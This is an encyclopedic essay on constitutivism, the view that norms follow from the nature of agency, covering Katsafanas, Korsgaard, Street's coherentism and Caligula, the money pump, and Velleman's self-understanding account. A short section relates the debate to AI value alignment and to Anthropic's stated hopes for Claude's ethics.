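# Constitutivism: deriving values from the nature of rational agency

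## How a norm could be built into being an agent

Constitutivism is the view in moral philosophy that some norms bind every agent because accepting them, or aiming to meet them, is part of being an agent. On the loosest reading, an agent is a being that acts for ends in light of its beliefs, but constitutivists disagree about what more agency requires. Christine Korsgaard, David Velleman, Michael Smith and Paul Katsafanas have each developed a version, starting from different ideas of agency and arriving at different norms. They all hope to show any agent that it already has certain commitments, whatever it happens to want.

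### From chess to action

Chess is the usual illustration. Suppose someone moves the pieces legally but makes no effort to checkmate her opponent, or even to hold a draw. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, argues that she is not playing chess. A player can have other aims, such as enjoying herself or teaching her opponent a new move, and she may pass up a mate in two to prolong the game. But checkmate is the one aim she can't give up while still playing chess. It therefore sets a standard for every player. A move that brings checkmate closer is to that extent a good move, and the player has a reason to make it.

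Katsafanas calls an aim of this sort a constitutive aim, and his definition has two parts. Let A be a type of attitude or event (playing chess, say) and let G be a goal. Then A constitutively aims at G if and only if:

- (i) each instance of A aims at G, and
- (ii) aiming at G is part of what makes something an instance of A.

Part (ii) implies part (i), and Katsafanas lists both only for clarity. He adds that the argument relies on part (i), the claim that the aim is present in every instance. Part (ii) explains why it would be.

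A father who loses to his daughter at chess on purpose is still playing chess in any ordinary sense. Katsafanas replies that he is playing a variant of chess, or a more complex version of it, in which a further aim modifies or overrules the aim of checkmate. Calling this just "chess" is like describing a candidate at a job interview as "talking", which is true but leaves out what an analysis of the activity needs. But if the father still has the aim of checkmate and overrules it, it is hard to say what having that aim consists in. If he lacks it, he has escaped the standard by playing a game similar to chess, and perhaps someone could escape the standards of action in the same way. David Enoch's "shmagency" objection develops that worry.

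An aim is only a fact about a person's psychology. To get from an aim to a reason, Katsafanas adds a principle he calls Success: anyone who has an aim thereby succeeds or fails according to whether she achieves it, and the aim gives her reasons to do what would achieve it. The principle covers every aim, however trivial. In *Constitutivism*, Katsafanas gives the example of Nolan, who aims to eat cake, and Franny, who doesn't. Other things being equal, Nolan has a reason to eat cake that Franny lacks. Katsafanas admits that reasons are easy to come by on this view. A constitutive aim would differ from Nolan's because everyone who engages in the relevant activity would have it.

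Put action itself in the place of chess and the argument runs as follows:

1. Every action aims at some goal G, and aiming at G is part of what makes it an action.
2. Whoever aims at G has a reason to pursue G (from Success).
3. So everyone who acts has a reason to pursue G.

A chess player can quit the game and still choose and do other things, but an agent can't decline to act while she goes on choosing and doing things, though she can fall asleep. Constitutivists call a feature of agency inescapable when no one can lack it while still choosing, acting or asking for reasons, and they claim that G is inescapable.

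Step 1 needs the most argument. Chess has rules and a definite way of winning, so we would expect it to have a constitutive aim. Actions are far more varied. Katsafanas's examples include brushing one's teeth, robbing a convenience store, flying to Chicago and deciding to take a nap, which have no obvious goal in common. Velleman proposes that all actions aim at self-understanding, and Katsafanas that they all aim, among other things, at meeting and overcoming resistance.

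A constitutivist can also make step 1 trivially true by building the desired norm into the definition of "action". Katsafanas illustrates this with driving. If we define driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, it follows that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights. But that reason comes only from the definition, which is a bad one, since many people drive without aiming to obey the law. Conceptions of agency range from thin ones, which assume perhaps only goal-directed movement, to thick ones, which build in more, such as self-reflection or inner unity. A thicker conception makes the derivation easier, but the derivation then proves less. Katsafanas says that a sound argument from bare goal-directed movement to a reason to help others would be "astonishing".

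Step 2 also has critics. If terrorism by definition aims at inflicting mass casualties for a political goal, Success implies that a terrorist has a reason to plant the bomb. Some philosophers reject this and say that an aim gives reasons only to someone who already has a reason to hold it. Others prefer a looser rule, on which rationality requires a person either to take the necessary means to an end or to give up the end, so the terrorist can comply by giving up terrorism. Katsafanas thinks constitutivists can accept the looser rule, because nobody who goes on acting can give up a constitutive aim, which leaves taking the means as the only way to comply. That seems right, but it establishes a requirement of rationality, and he concedes that he would need a further argument to get from such requirements to reasons. The view that an aim gives reasons only if there is already a reason to hold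 it is harder for him to accommodate, because it raises the question of what reason anyone has to act at all. He answers that this question may make no sense when asked about an activity that nobody who asks it can avoid.

Korsgaard's theory relies on a constitutive principle rather than a constitutive aim. Such a principle is a rule that one must be governed by to count as acting at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) recounts one of her illustrations, a house. The function of a house is to be a habitable shelter, so the standard of being habitable comes from the kind of thing a house is rather than from outside. For action, her principle is Immanuel Kant's Categorical Imperative, which requires an agent to test her motives by asking whether the principle behind them could be a law for everyone. Kantians distrust aims as a foundation because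 they regard aims as external to the will, so an agent directed by them would not be governing herself. Katsafanas therefore calls the principle-based theories Kantian and the aim-based ones Humean, after David Hume, who held that reason finds the means to ends it does not set.

Aim-based and principle-based theories are open to attack in different places. An aim-based theory needs Success to turn a psychological fact into a reason. Katsafanas argues in *Constitutivism* that a principle-based theory needs no such step, since a principle already has normative content. He is more cautious in his 2018 chapter, where he adds a linking claim to Korsgaard's principle-based theory too, that anyone who takes part in a practice with a constitutive principle should try to conform to it. Either way, the advantage is modest, because a theorist who says that principles govern all action has to defend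 a richer account of action at the outset than one who says only that all action has an aim.

### Why philosophers want such reasons

Constitutivism responds to a dispute that J. L. Mackie and Bernard Williams started in the 1970s. Katsafanas explains the dispute with two examples. In the first, Allen wants to see a film and Betty doesn't, so Allen has a reason to go to the cinema and Betty has none. Here the reason plainly depends on the desire. Now suppose that Allen is a sociopath who wants revenge on his uncle for past slights and stands to inherit his money. He has no qualms about hurting people and is confident that he won't be caught. Every motive he has favours murdering his uncle, but most people still want to say that he has a reason not to.

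Internalists about reasons hold that an agent has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would promote some desire or aim that she has, or would have after deliberating in a procedurally rational way, meaning in an orderly way that need not reach any particular conclusion. This view handles the film case well but has trouble with the uncle case, because better deliberation might only help Allen plan the murder. Externalists hold that an agent can have a reason even if no such desire or aim stands behind it, before or after deliberation. They can easily say that Allen has a reason to spare his uncle, but they must then explain what this reason is and how it could move him. Williams argued that only something that motivates a person can explain what she intentionally does, and an external reason is by definition one that may connect with none of her motives. Mackie objected on metaphysical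 grounds that a value that existed independently of what anyone wanted, with a demand for action built into it, would be unlike anything else in the universe.

Constitutivists agree with internalists that reasons depend on an agent's aims (or, for Kantians, on principles she is already committed to), but they add that at least one of these aims or principles is not optional. If every action aims at G, and Allen would frustrate G by killing his uncle, then Allen's own aims give him a reason not to kill him, even though none of his particular desires does. Such a norm would be categorical in the sense that it applies to an agent whatever the agent happens to want. Katsafanas reserves "categorical" for reasons that depend on no motive, so he calls reasons that come from a constitutive aim universal but not necessarily categorical.

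Even if constitutivism shows that every agent has a certain reason, other reasons could still outweigh it. A chess player always has some reason to go for checkmate, but if she notices that her house is on fire, she has a much better reason to stop and call the fire brigade. Katsafanas allows that a constitutive aim might in principle yield only weak reasons that other reasons always outweigh. Allen's reason to spare his uncle could therefore be real but still be outweighed by the inheritance, unless the theory also shows that it has enough weight.

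### Content, authority and convergence

Constitutivism raises three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. The question of content is which norms a derivation yields. The question of authority is why those norms bind an agent who would rather ignore them. The question of convergence is whether other minds would actually come to act on them.

Constitutivists differ widely on which norms they derive from agency. The least ambitious derive only the instrumental principle, which requires an agent to take the known necessary means to her ends or give up the ends. Sharon Street goes little further. She allows coherence among one's values as a standard, and accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued only the suffering of others would have reason to torture people. Velleman claims more, deriving norms that "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing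 it". Katsafanas thinks that his own version can rule out some ethical views but cannot single out one as correct. Korsgaard claims the most, since she thinks that the nature of agency yields "Enlightenment morality". Katsafanas glosses this as roughly the moral outlook of educated urban liberals in the United States and Europe today. If the gloss is fair, readers have reason to recheck her premises, because it would be quite a coincidence if the bare idea of an agent contained the opinions of one social class in one period.

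The chess analogy is most appealing as an account of a norm's authority. To explain why you should keep to the speed limit, someone has to mention something else you care about, such as fines or the safety of other drivers. But if a chess player asks why she should care about capturing a queen, it is enough to point to the game she is playing. That answer works only for someone who is playing, so constitutivism depends heavily on the claim that nobody can opt out of agency.

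A proof about what agents have reason to value would not settle whether their values would converge. *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, by the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai, describes one scenario in which there are facts about what everyone should value, successful civilisations tend to discover them, and most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences. In another, such facts also exist and most minds have a part that can discover them and be moved by them, but this part does not fully control what the mind does, so each being ends up with some shared moral values and some idiosyncratic ones. A sound constitutivist derivation with rich content would be compatible with both scenarios, because every agent would by definition have the constitutive aim but could hold it weakly or never work out what it implies. A derivation that yielded only coherence would fit Dai's less hopeful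 scenarios, in which there are no facts about what everyone should value and reflection leads each person to different values, perhaps because of something as minor as whether she drank coffee first.

### Parochial values and artificial minds

Much of what people care about seems hard to derive from agency. Desires for bodily comfort and for sex are widespread among humans, but as Katsafanas notes, they are not present in every action, and a being with a different body might have neither. Korsgaard gives the example of Camille, who thinks of herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and so has special obligations to her pupils, compatriots and friends. The idea of an agent includes none of these particular commitments. Such values are parochial, meaning that humans have them because of their particular biology, history and culture, and other rational beings might lack them.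 If human values also have many independent parts that no short principle could capture (the claim known as complexity of value), a derivation from agency could miss much of what people value.

AI researchers have taken up the question because they must decide what an artificial agent should value, and they want to know how much of human ethics is parochial. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, an interviewer asked the AI researcher davidad whether liberalism or Buddhism is "natural", meaning that independent minds would discover it and broadly agree on it. If enough of what humans care about were natural in this sense, developers could rely on a capable system to find those values itself, but they would still need it to act on them. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less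 any final goal, is a reason to doubt that it would.

Some researchers are also motivated by distrust of human values as a target for alignment. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They also give evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines the case for trusting them. Norms that followed from agency as such would not obviously have this defect, since they would also apply to agents with a quite different evolutionary past, or none.

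In a January 2026 document on the character it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic says that if there is a "true, universal ethics" that binds all rational agents independently of their psychology or culture, it hopes Claude will be good by that standard. If there isn't, the company falls back on whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grew in ways their adherents endorsed. Failing that, it falls back on the document's own ideals of honesty, harmlessness and care for everyone affected, as people committed to them would refine them. Constitutivism is one of the few worked-out proposals for how a universal ethics of this kind could exist. On its most modest versions, though, the universal requirements are little more than consistency between means and ends, so nearly everything that people would recognise as ethics would have to come from the fallbacks.

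## Means-end consistency and coherence, the least that agency requires

*What is Constructivism?* (Sebo 2009) illustrates the most modest derivation of a norm from agency with a woman who says that she has reason to eat tacos, knows that she can only get them by going to Taco Bell, and says that she has no reason to go there. She has the facts right. If she merely thought the drive was too long, she would have some reason to go and a better one to stay at home. But she sees nothing in favour of the one act that would get her tacos, so it is hard to say what her valuing them could consist in. She may crave tacos or like the thought of them, but if she took herself to have a reason to eat them, some of that reason would carry over to the trip.

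Sebo attributes the argument to Sharon Street, who draws the stronger conclusion that the woman is failing to be a rational agent at all, rather than making a mistake about her reasons. The example doesn't seem to support this, since she might manage the rest of her day well. It is safer to conclude that she doesn't value the tacos.

### Take the means or drop the end

The instrumental principle turns this thought into a requirement. In its wide form it reads:

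Rationality requires that (if you intend E, and believe that you must intend M to achieve E, then you intend M).

"Requires" applies to everything inside the brackets, so an agent can also comply by giving up E, as the terrorist could by giving up terrorism. On a narrow reading, anyone who intends E and has the belief must intend M. But as Way points out in *Instrumental Rationality*, you ought not to take the means to an end if they would be wicked or crazy.

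The wide form demands very little. It concerns three attitudes: the intention to pursue E, the belief about M, and the intention to do M. Of the eight ways an agent can have or lack these attitudes, the principle forbids only having the first two without the third. Some permitted combinations include the intention to pursue E, whatever E is, so the principle does not rule out any end, even committing murder or counting blades of grass. Some means, such as staying alive, serve almost any end, so agents with very different ends may still pursue some of the same things.

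The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* sets out the objection that the wide form treats all ways of complying alike. A student might intend to pass a test and believe that she must study to pass, but not intend to study. She could comply by starting to study, by giving up on passing, or by talking herself out of the belief that she needs to study, though the last looks like self-deception. A defender of the wide form can answer that the instrumental principle is only one requirement among several, and that it doesn't have to condemn wishful thinking because norms about evidence already do.

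Another worry is that nobody could break a norm of this kind. If the woman who sees no reason to go to Taco Bell doesn't value tacos, she hasn't violated anything. Street's answer, as Levy (2019) presents it in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, is that only clear-eyed failure is impossible. Someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately may not realise that she has to fly. On Street's view, she implicitly judges that she has reason to take the means, whatever they are, so she has a reason to take the plane and can be wrong about her own reasons. People can also judge correctly and still fail in what they intend, like a smoker who has decided to quit, sees every reason to stop buying cigarettes and buys another packet.

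### Street's web of values

Street builds a general theory of reasons on this base. She calls it constructivism, but Katsafanas treats it as a form of constitutivism that starts from valuing rather than acting. It is Humean because it denies that all valuers must value some particular thing, such as humanity or freedom. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her 2008 definition, on which a consideration is a reason for an agent A when the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons".

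To avoid assuming the values that she wants to explain, Street describes this standpoint formally. Valuing something means taking oneself to have a reason, and Katsafanas lists three features that she thinks distinguish it from desire:

- Someone who values an end also values what she is fully aware is the necessary means to it.
- Valuing involves a wide range of emotions.
- Valuing has more structure than desire, because the valuer experiences specific features of the world as calling for specific responses.

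The practical point of view, then, is that of anyone who values anything at all. A claim about an agent's reasons is true if it follows, logically or instrumentally, from her point of view and the non-normative facts.

When an agent's values conflict, the more deeply held one determines what the agent has reason to do. Levy recounts Street's example of a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to lead a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her judgment about a long life supports many of her other judgments and is supported by them, so she has reason not to eat the chili.

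Levy's objection concerns conflicts that no deeper value settles. You judge that you ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also the salad rather than the soup, knowing that you can't have both. Street has to say that neither is a genuine judgment, so neither creates a reason. Yet both dishes are nice, filling and cheap, and it seems obvious that you have some reason to eat each of them. Street might appeal to your earlier judgment that you ought to have lunch. But on her principle, a reason to pursue an end gives you a reason to take only the necessary means to it, and neither dish is necessary. If the principle also covered sufficient means, a hungry person would have a reason to kill herself, since that too would end her hunger. Street can still say that you have reason to have one dish or the other. But she has trouble explaining how the soup's merits could count in its favour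 when your judgments about it are confused, although confusion this direct is probably rare.

Street also accepts that nobody can value a thing while thinking, in full awareness, that there is no reason at all to value it. Kantians use this premise to reach a much stronger conclusion. If a woman values her job, we can ask why. She might value it because it pays for her daughter's schooling, and value the schooling because she wants her daughter to live well. Kantians argue that these questions can only end in the value of humanity, roughly the capacity to set ends for oneself, on which all her other reasons depend.

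Street thinks that the regress needs no such stopping point. On her view, only an agent's other values can justify a value. The agent tries to make her values consistent, and nothing further grounds the whole set. Coherence is the only standard that the practical point of view imposes. Street also poses a dilemma for the Kantian who says that an agent "must" value humanity. If the "must" states a normative truth that holds independently of what anyone values, the Kantian has become a realist, which constructivists want to avoid being. If it only states a conceptual truth, like "a parent must have a child", it gives nobody a reason to do anything.

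A Kantian can reply that Street also considers the instrumental principle a conceptual truth, yet thinks it generates reasons. The reply has some force, but the instrumental principle derives reasons from ends the agent already has, so it never has to supply the first reason. To use the principle in the same way, a Kantian has to find something that is a means to every end, and then show that it amounts to morality.

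### The coherent Caligula

On Street's theory, the coherent Caligula has reason to torture people, and many philosophers think this refutes the theory. He knows all the relevant facts, takes the necessary means to his ends, delights in the results and has no value that conflicts with torture. He meets every formal condition for valuing, and his judgment that he has reason to torture withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all his other judgments. Kantians deny that such an agent could exist, while realists think he could but would be wrong about what he has reason to do.

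A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), summarises four replies from Street's paper of that name. First, real human beings are very unlikely to meet the strict conditions. Second, if we could imagine Caligula in full and vivid detail, the idea that he has such reasons would probably seem less counterintuitive. Third, his reasons aren't ours, so we can still condemn him. Fourth, we would be within our rights to stop him.

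The first reply is the most useful in practice, since a real torturer usually also cares about something that counts against torture. The second is a guess about our imaginations, and the extra detail might make Caligula more horrifying. The last two are correct on Street's theory, but they don't answer the original complaint. People who object to Caligula usually want to say that he is getting something wrong, and Street can only say that he acts against values the rest of us hold.

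Her better defence is that the alternatives are worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks the failure of realism and Kantian constructivism forces us into the Humean view. Her case against realism is partly an evolutionary debunking argument. She asks how natural selection could have led us to truths that hold independently of anything we value. She argues that if there were such truths, we would have no more reason to think we had found them than Caligula has, or an equally coherent person who values only counting blades of grass. Critics reply that this treats the possible moral systems as about equally likely to be true, like tickets in a fair lottery, and that she hasn't shown why we should. On their view, a realist who is already confident that torture is wrong need not begin by treating Caligula's view as equally probable. That reply blocks the argument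 only for people willing to rely on their moral convictions while the reliability of those convictions is in question.

Street also compares moral commitment with love. A person's love for her husband depends on her having happened to meet him, but this doesn't make it move her any less. Michael Bratman objects that how strongly love moves someone is different from its authority over what she should do, and that Caligula's passion for torture could be just as strong.

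Other Humeans have tried to exclude Caligula by adding something to coherence. James Lenman appeals to deliberation within a community whose members integrate their commitments over time, and treats a Caligula as a sign of political collapse rather than of faulty reflection. Dale Dorsey holds that the immoralist is socially dysfunctional and undermines our shared understanding of ourselves as socially productive beings. Both proposals may describe human beings well, but they draw on facts about social creatures that the bare idea of valuing doesn't include. In later work, Street herself has explored whether every agent faces the problem of attachment and loss, and whether an ethics of compassion might be the best solution. This would give her much more than coherence if it worked, but she would have to show that a Caligula who fears losing his pleasures does better to stop identifying with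 them than to guard them.

### The money pump

Coherence also concerns how preferences fit together, and the best-known argument here is the money pump. An agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in each case strongly enough to pay 1 for the swap. She starts with A. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and a payment of 1, then B for C and another 1, then A for B and another 1. She accepts each time. After three swaps she holds A again and is 3 poorer, and the trader can start over.

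If the argument works, it rules out circular preferences, at least for an agent who cares about money. Strict pairwise preferences among three options can form eight patterns. Two are circles, and the argument permits the other six, which are the possible rankings from best to worst. It also doesn't determine which of her three preferences an agent with circular preferences should change. And the trader can't exploit Caligula, because ranking outcomes by how much suffering they contain is as coherent as ranking them by how much happiness they contain.

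Critics have pointed out that an agent who looks ahead can escape. Suppose she knows that there will be three offers and that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can foresee that if she held B, she would pay to get back to A. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean paying 2 more to swap C for A, even though she prefers C. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and leaves with C, having paid 1 for something she prefers to what she had.

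Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz answered with a sequence of offers that catches an agent with foresight. She again starts with A, and the trading ends as soon as she accepts an offer:

1. She can pay 1 to end the trading at once and keep A.
2. If she declines, she can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she declines again, she can swap A for C at no charge.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C, since she prefers it to A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between B and paying 1 to keep A, and she pays. Yet she could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers. One response is that a resolute agent would decide at the outset to decline everything and stick to her plan. That would save her money, but she would have to turn down C at the end while still preferring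 it to A.

Some philosophers also doubt that a loss of this kind shows irrationality. An agent with circular preferences who never meets such a trader may lose nothing. Constitutivists face a further difficulty, because the agent in the first version makes three deliberate trades and has a reason for each. She is plainly acting, even if badly by her own standards. The money pump therefore gives most agents a practical reason to avoid circular preferences, but it does not show that having orderly preferences is part of being an agent.

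### Why be coherent?

Philosophers call the norms of means-end consistency and coherence norms of structural rationality, because they concern how an agent's mental states fit together. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of someone who violates such norms by believing that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs and that she has overcooked the eggs. Even these modest norms need a defence of their authority. Leffler (2024) argues in *Rationality, Shmationality* that constitutivists can't explain why such norms bind everyone they should bind, because a being could closely resemble an agent but lack whatever feature the norms come from.

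One constitutivist defence is that agency is inescapable, because trying to give it up is itself an exercise of agency. Leffler replies that this applies only to beings who are already agents. He imagines Martians who have no intentions and are moved by pairs of beliefs and desires, and Saturnians moved by "besires", single states that both represent a fact and aim to bring it about. They are intelligent, they seem to deliberate, and they can fail to take the available means to their ends. If the instrumental principle binds us because it is part of what an intention is, it doesn't bind them. Giving a separate explanation of why it binds each kind of mind would be ad hoc.

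A constitutivist could respond that the principle comes with having ends of any sort, which Martians do have. Leffler answers by imagining Jupiterians, whose desires are merely felt urges with no rational principle built in. But an urge to eat tacos that never inclines anyone towards getting them looks like the craving of the woman who saw no reason to go to Taco Bell. It isn't clear that a being with only such urges has ends at all, or that it would be irrational if it didn't take the means to satisfy them. Leffler stipulates that Jupiterians are sophisticated enough to take part in our normative practices, but a constitutivist could fairly ask whether they could be that sophisticated without having ends.

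The other defence is that coherent agency is valuable. Leffler replies that this value might support a slightly different norm equally well, such as one that requires means-end coherence except at 2:00 a.m. on Tuesdays. Sometimes it would support the different norm better. For example, if a burglar will kill your family unless you are incoherent, you should be incoherent. This is a serious problem for anyone who bases the authority of coherence on its benefits, as Leffler takes Michael Smith and Michael Bratman to do. It is less of a problem for Street, who never says that coherence is beneficial. She says that someone who takes nothing to be a reason isn't an agent and has no reason to become one.

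Leffler suggests that constitutivists might do better to give up the claim that these norms bind every possible agent and near-agent, and settle for norms that bind at least the vast majority of human beings.

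## Self-understanding and overcoming resistance as aims of every action

Means-end consistency and coherence put no limit on what an agent may value, so Street has to accept that her coherent Caligula may value what he does. David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas try to find a limit by arguing that all actions share an aim. Velleman thinks this aim is self-understanding. Katsafanas thinks every action aims both at overcoming resistance and at a kind of approval that survives full knowledge of one's motives.

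### Knowing what you are doing

Velleman begins with an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves. Someone walking to her office doesn't study her feet or search her motives to find out where she is going. Katsafanas sets out the derivation in five steps:

1. An agent who is intentionally doing something knows that she is doing it, and knows it without observation.
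2. The best explanation is that agents want to know what they are doing, and satisfy this desire by forming self-fulfilling beliefs about what they will do.
3. So this desire is among the causes of every action, and its being there is part of what makes something an action.
4. So every action has the constitutive aim of knowing what one is doing.
5. By Success, the principle that aims give reasons, agents have reason to act in ways that promote this knowledge.

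To understand step 2, suppose you want a cup of coffee and know that you want one. If you go to the kitchen, you will know what you are doing if you fill a cup, but not if you pour the pot down the sink. A desire to know what you are doing therefore inclines you towards filling the cup. It also gives you a motive to do whatever you already expect to do, because that makes your expectation true. A reviewer of Velleman's 1989 book *Practical Reflection* summed up the result by saying that intentions are "simply self-fulfilling expectations". If so, you know without looking that you are getting coffee because you expected to get it and that expectation helped make you do it.

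In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) explains that knowing what you are doing, in the sense he means, requires a description of the action that implicitly explains why you are performing it. This is fuller than the knowledge someone has when she merely knows that she is pouring coffee down the sink. If you find yourself shopping for yet another pair of shoes and wonder what you are doing, "buying shoes I don't need" is accurate but doesn't explain why you are doing it. Not needing the shoes makes the purchase harder to understand, which is why Velleman counts it as a reason against buying them. On his view, a reason for an action is a consideration in light of which the action would make sense. This account covers some reasons that means-end reasoning handles badly. For example, a man who says that he is whistling because he is happy has given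 a reason, even though he isn't whistling to achieve anything.

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, uses two catches to show that action involves more than an ordinary goal. In one, a child knocks a glass off the table and your hand shoots out and catches it before you fully realise that it is falling. In the other, an older child calls "Here, catch!" and you catch the glass on purpose. Your movement has the same goal both times, but only the second catch is fully an action, because you consciously direct only that one. Velleman later disowned the paper's account of the aim, but he still holds that action requires something more than goal-directed behaviour.

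In *Responses to Critics*, Velleman (2014) illustrates the change with someone who starts to sob uncontrollably, then realises what he is crying about and settles down to have a good cry. Grief is still his main motive. The drive towards self-understanding is a second-order motive that can only reinforce or oppose the grief. If he had been unable to think of anything to cry about, his tears would have tapered off.

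The second step is open to doubt because the knowledge seems to have a simpler explanation. A woman who has decided to get coffee will usually know that she is getting it, whether or not she has any desire to know. Velleman would say that this leaves the decision itself unexplained. He argues that the desire explains several things at once, including how people choose between alternatives and commit themselves to future actions. It would also give them a reason to have orderly preferences even if they never met a trader with a money pump, because an agent can sum up and understand preferences that satisfy the axioms of decision theory. He grants that this isn't a deductive proof.

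Hazlett (2009), in a review of *How We Get Along*, objects that he can unwrap a bagel and bite into it simply because he is hungry. Eating it makes sense, but he isn't trying to do something that makes sense. Velleman answers that the process is largely unconscious. He cites decades of social psychology experiments in which people come to believe what experimenters induced them to assert, or display emotions that experimenters led them to attribute to themselves. These findings are good evidence that people like their behaviour to fit their picture of themselves, but they don't show that this motive is present in every action, which step 3 requires.

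Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, raises a different problem. As Velleman reports it, Clark asks why a cook who makes shrimp Alfredo needs any aim beyond behaving intelligibly with respect to shrimp Alfredo. Someone looking for her keys wants to find her keys, and needn't have a general aim of finding whatever she looks for. If every action had only its own specific aim, no single standard would apply to them all. Velleman replies that before the cook settles on a dish, he chooses between options by asking which makes more sense, so his aim at that point can't be about one particular dish. This reply seems right for choices people think about, but it is less convincing for the bagel.

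Even if the aim is always there, an agent might ask why it deserves any authority. In his 2004 replies, Velleman concedes that being unable to step back from this drive doesn't oblige anyone to approve of it. He suggests that agents adopt a norm of making sense because consciously following a norm makes their behaviour even easier to understand. That could explain why agents endorse the aim, but the explanation relies on the aim it is supposed to support.

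### How making sense might favour morality

The theory does little to exclude Caligula when it is applied to one agent at a time. Jonathan Dancy asked why a victim's screams wouldn't give a torturer a reason to continue, since he can tell from them that he is causing intolerable pain. Velleman answers that knowing the effects of an action isn't the same as understanding why one is performing it. But Caligula has that understanding too, since he knows that he loves suffering and can explain his conduct by it.

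In *Acting* (2009), the opening chapter of *How We Get Along*, Velleman says that rational agency doesn't require moral patterns in a way of life but does induce them, through a gradual and contingent process of collective reasoning. He compares agents to improvising actors who play themselves. Each does what would make sense for someone with her wants, habits and emotions, but what makes sense for her also depends on what the others do. For example, it is hard to reply intelligibly to someone whose remark you didn't understand, or who has misunderstood yours.

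The actors therefore develop shared scenarios that they can repeat and vary. A customer and a shopkeeper who both know how a purchase normally goes can each understand what the other is doing and their own part in it. Velleman (2009) says in *Theory* that people tend to converge on ways of acting that others will recognise as ways of being understood. They also coordinate what they admire, resent or laugh at, and avoid unnecessary exceptions, because this makes their shared way of life easier to follow.

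According to Hazlett, Velleman thinks that these pressures favour universality, transparency and mutuality. Patterns that hold for everyone are easier to grasp than patterns full of exceptions. Honest people are easier to understand than liars, and a liar also has to keep track of the difference between what he is doing and what he appears to be doing. People who understand each other's point of view can improvise together more reliably. These tendencies look somewhat like morality, which is why Velleman says practical reason favours morality without requiring it.

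These pressures apply to whole ways of life, but only weakly to a particular act. The sociopath who wants to murder his uncle has an entirely intelligible plan, even if he has to keep it secret. A way of life can also be easy to understand and still be unjust. For example, a caste system with public, stable rules gives everyone a clear role. Velleman could object to its exceptions, but a single exception that everyone knows about is not very complicated.

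Hazlett points out that the theory is conservative, because it never requires people to change in ways that wouldn't make sense given their present conception of themselves. It implies that people who can't make honest sense of themselves without traditional gender roles shouldn't give those roles up. The same would seem to apply to a committed racist who can find no intelligible way to drink from the same fountain as the people she despises. Velleman does allow people to experiment with new ways of living, even if this means pretending at first. But the racist needs a reason to start experimenting, and her self-understanding may not give her one.

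In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman (2013) denies that any morality is universally valid. He thinks that communities construct even their repertoires of possible actions, so people in one may face choices that people in another have never imagined. Their moralities share themes, but distant communities might never converge, even ideally. So although every agent aims at self-understanding, the moral norms that this aim supports are local.

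### Approval and resistance

Katsafanas's first aim, agential activity, comes from a contrast between two ways of avoiding someone. You might deliberately spurn a person, or you might keep away from him because of an anxiety that you haven't recognised. You seem to be more active in the first case. Katsafanas proposes that an agent is active in producing her action if and only if:

- (a) she approves of the action, and
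- (b) further knowledge of the motives that led to it would not undermine her approval.

Katsafanas argues that anyone who deliberates is committed to aiming at stable approval of their own action. Deliberation is supposed to settle what you will do, which involves ranking one option above the others and so aspiring to approve of what you do. The approval should also be stable, meaning it wouldn't disappear if you learned more about what was moving you. The argument covers only reflective action, and Katsafanas admits that this aim yields very little on its own, because it doesn't specify the grounds on which people approve of things. Someone like Caligula would meet both conditions if he knew all his motives and was delighted with them.

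The second aim is meant to add content. Katsafanas takes it from Friedrich Nietzsche, who held that human beings are moved by drives. A drive differs from an ordinary desire in having both an aim and an object. The sex drive aims at sexual activity, and a particular person may become its object for a time, but no object completes or satisfies it. From this Katsafanas argues as follows:

1. Drives motivate human actions.
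2. A drive moves a person to engage in a characteristic activity, rather than to obtain some object and stop.
3. So a person moved by a drive continually seeks new objects on which to direct the activity.
4. In seeking new objects, she seeks new resistances to overcome.
5. So every action that a drive motivates aims at encountering and overcoming resistance.

Katsafanas identifies the aim of overcoming resistance with what Nietzsche called the will to power. In his own example, he aims both to write a chapter and to write it in a way that presents him with difficulties. By the principle Success, everyone then has a reason to do things that offer resistance to overcome.

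The two aims also work together. If the aim of overcoming resistance helps to produce every action, then an agent stably approves of an action only if she would still approve on learning that this aim helped produce it. Katsafanas argues that she must either deplore action as such or approve of the aim. If she approves, she can use the aim to assess her other values and reject those that conflict with it. Valuing the avoidance of all difficulty would presumably conflict with it. It isn't obvious that Caligula's love of suffering would, since tyranny also involves overcoming resistance.

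It is hard to believe that every human action aims at overcoming resistance. A reviewer of *The Nietzschean Self*, a later book by Katsafanas, called the claim "rather incredible". Someone who lies down for a nap seems to want as little resistance as possible. Katsafanas accepts that the claim is counterintuitive but says that empirical and philosophical work on motivation supports it. Step 4 looks like the weakest point. A person may want a new object for her drive because it will be easier than the last one. She will probably still meet some resistance, but she can expect it without aiming at it.

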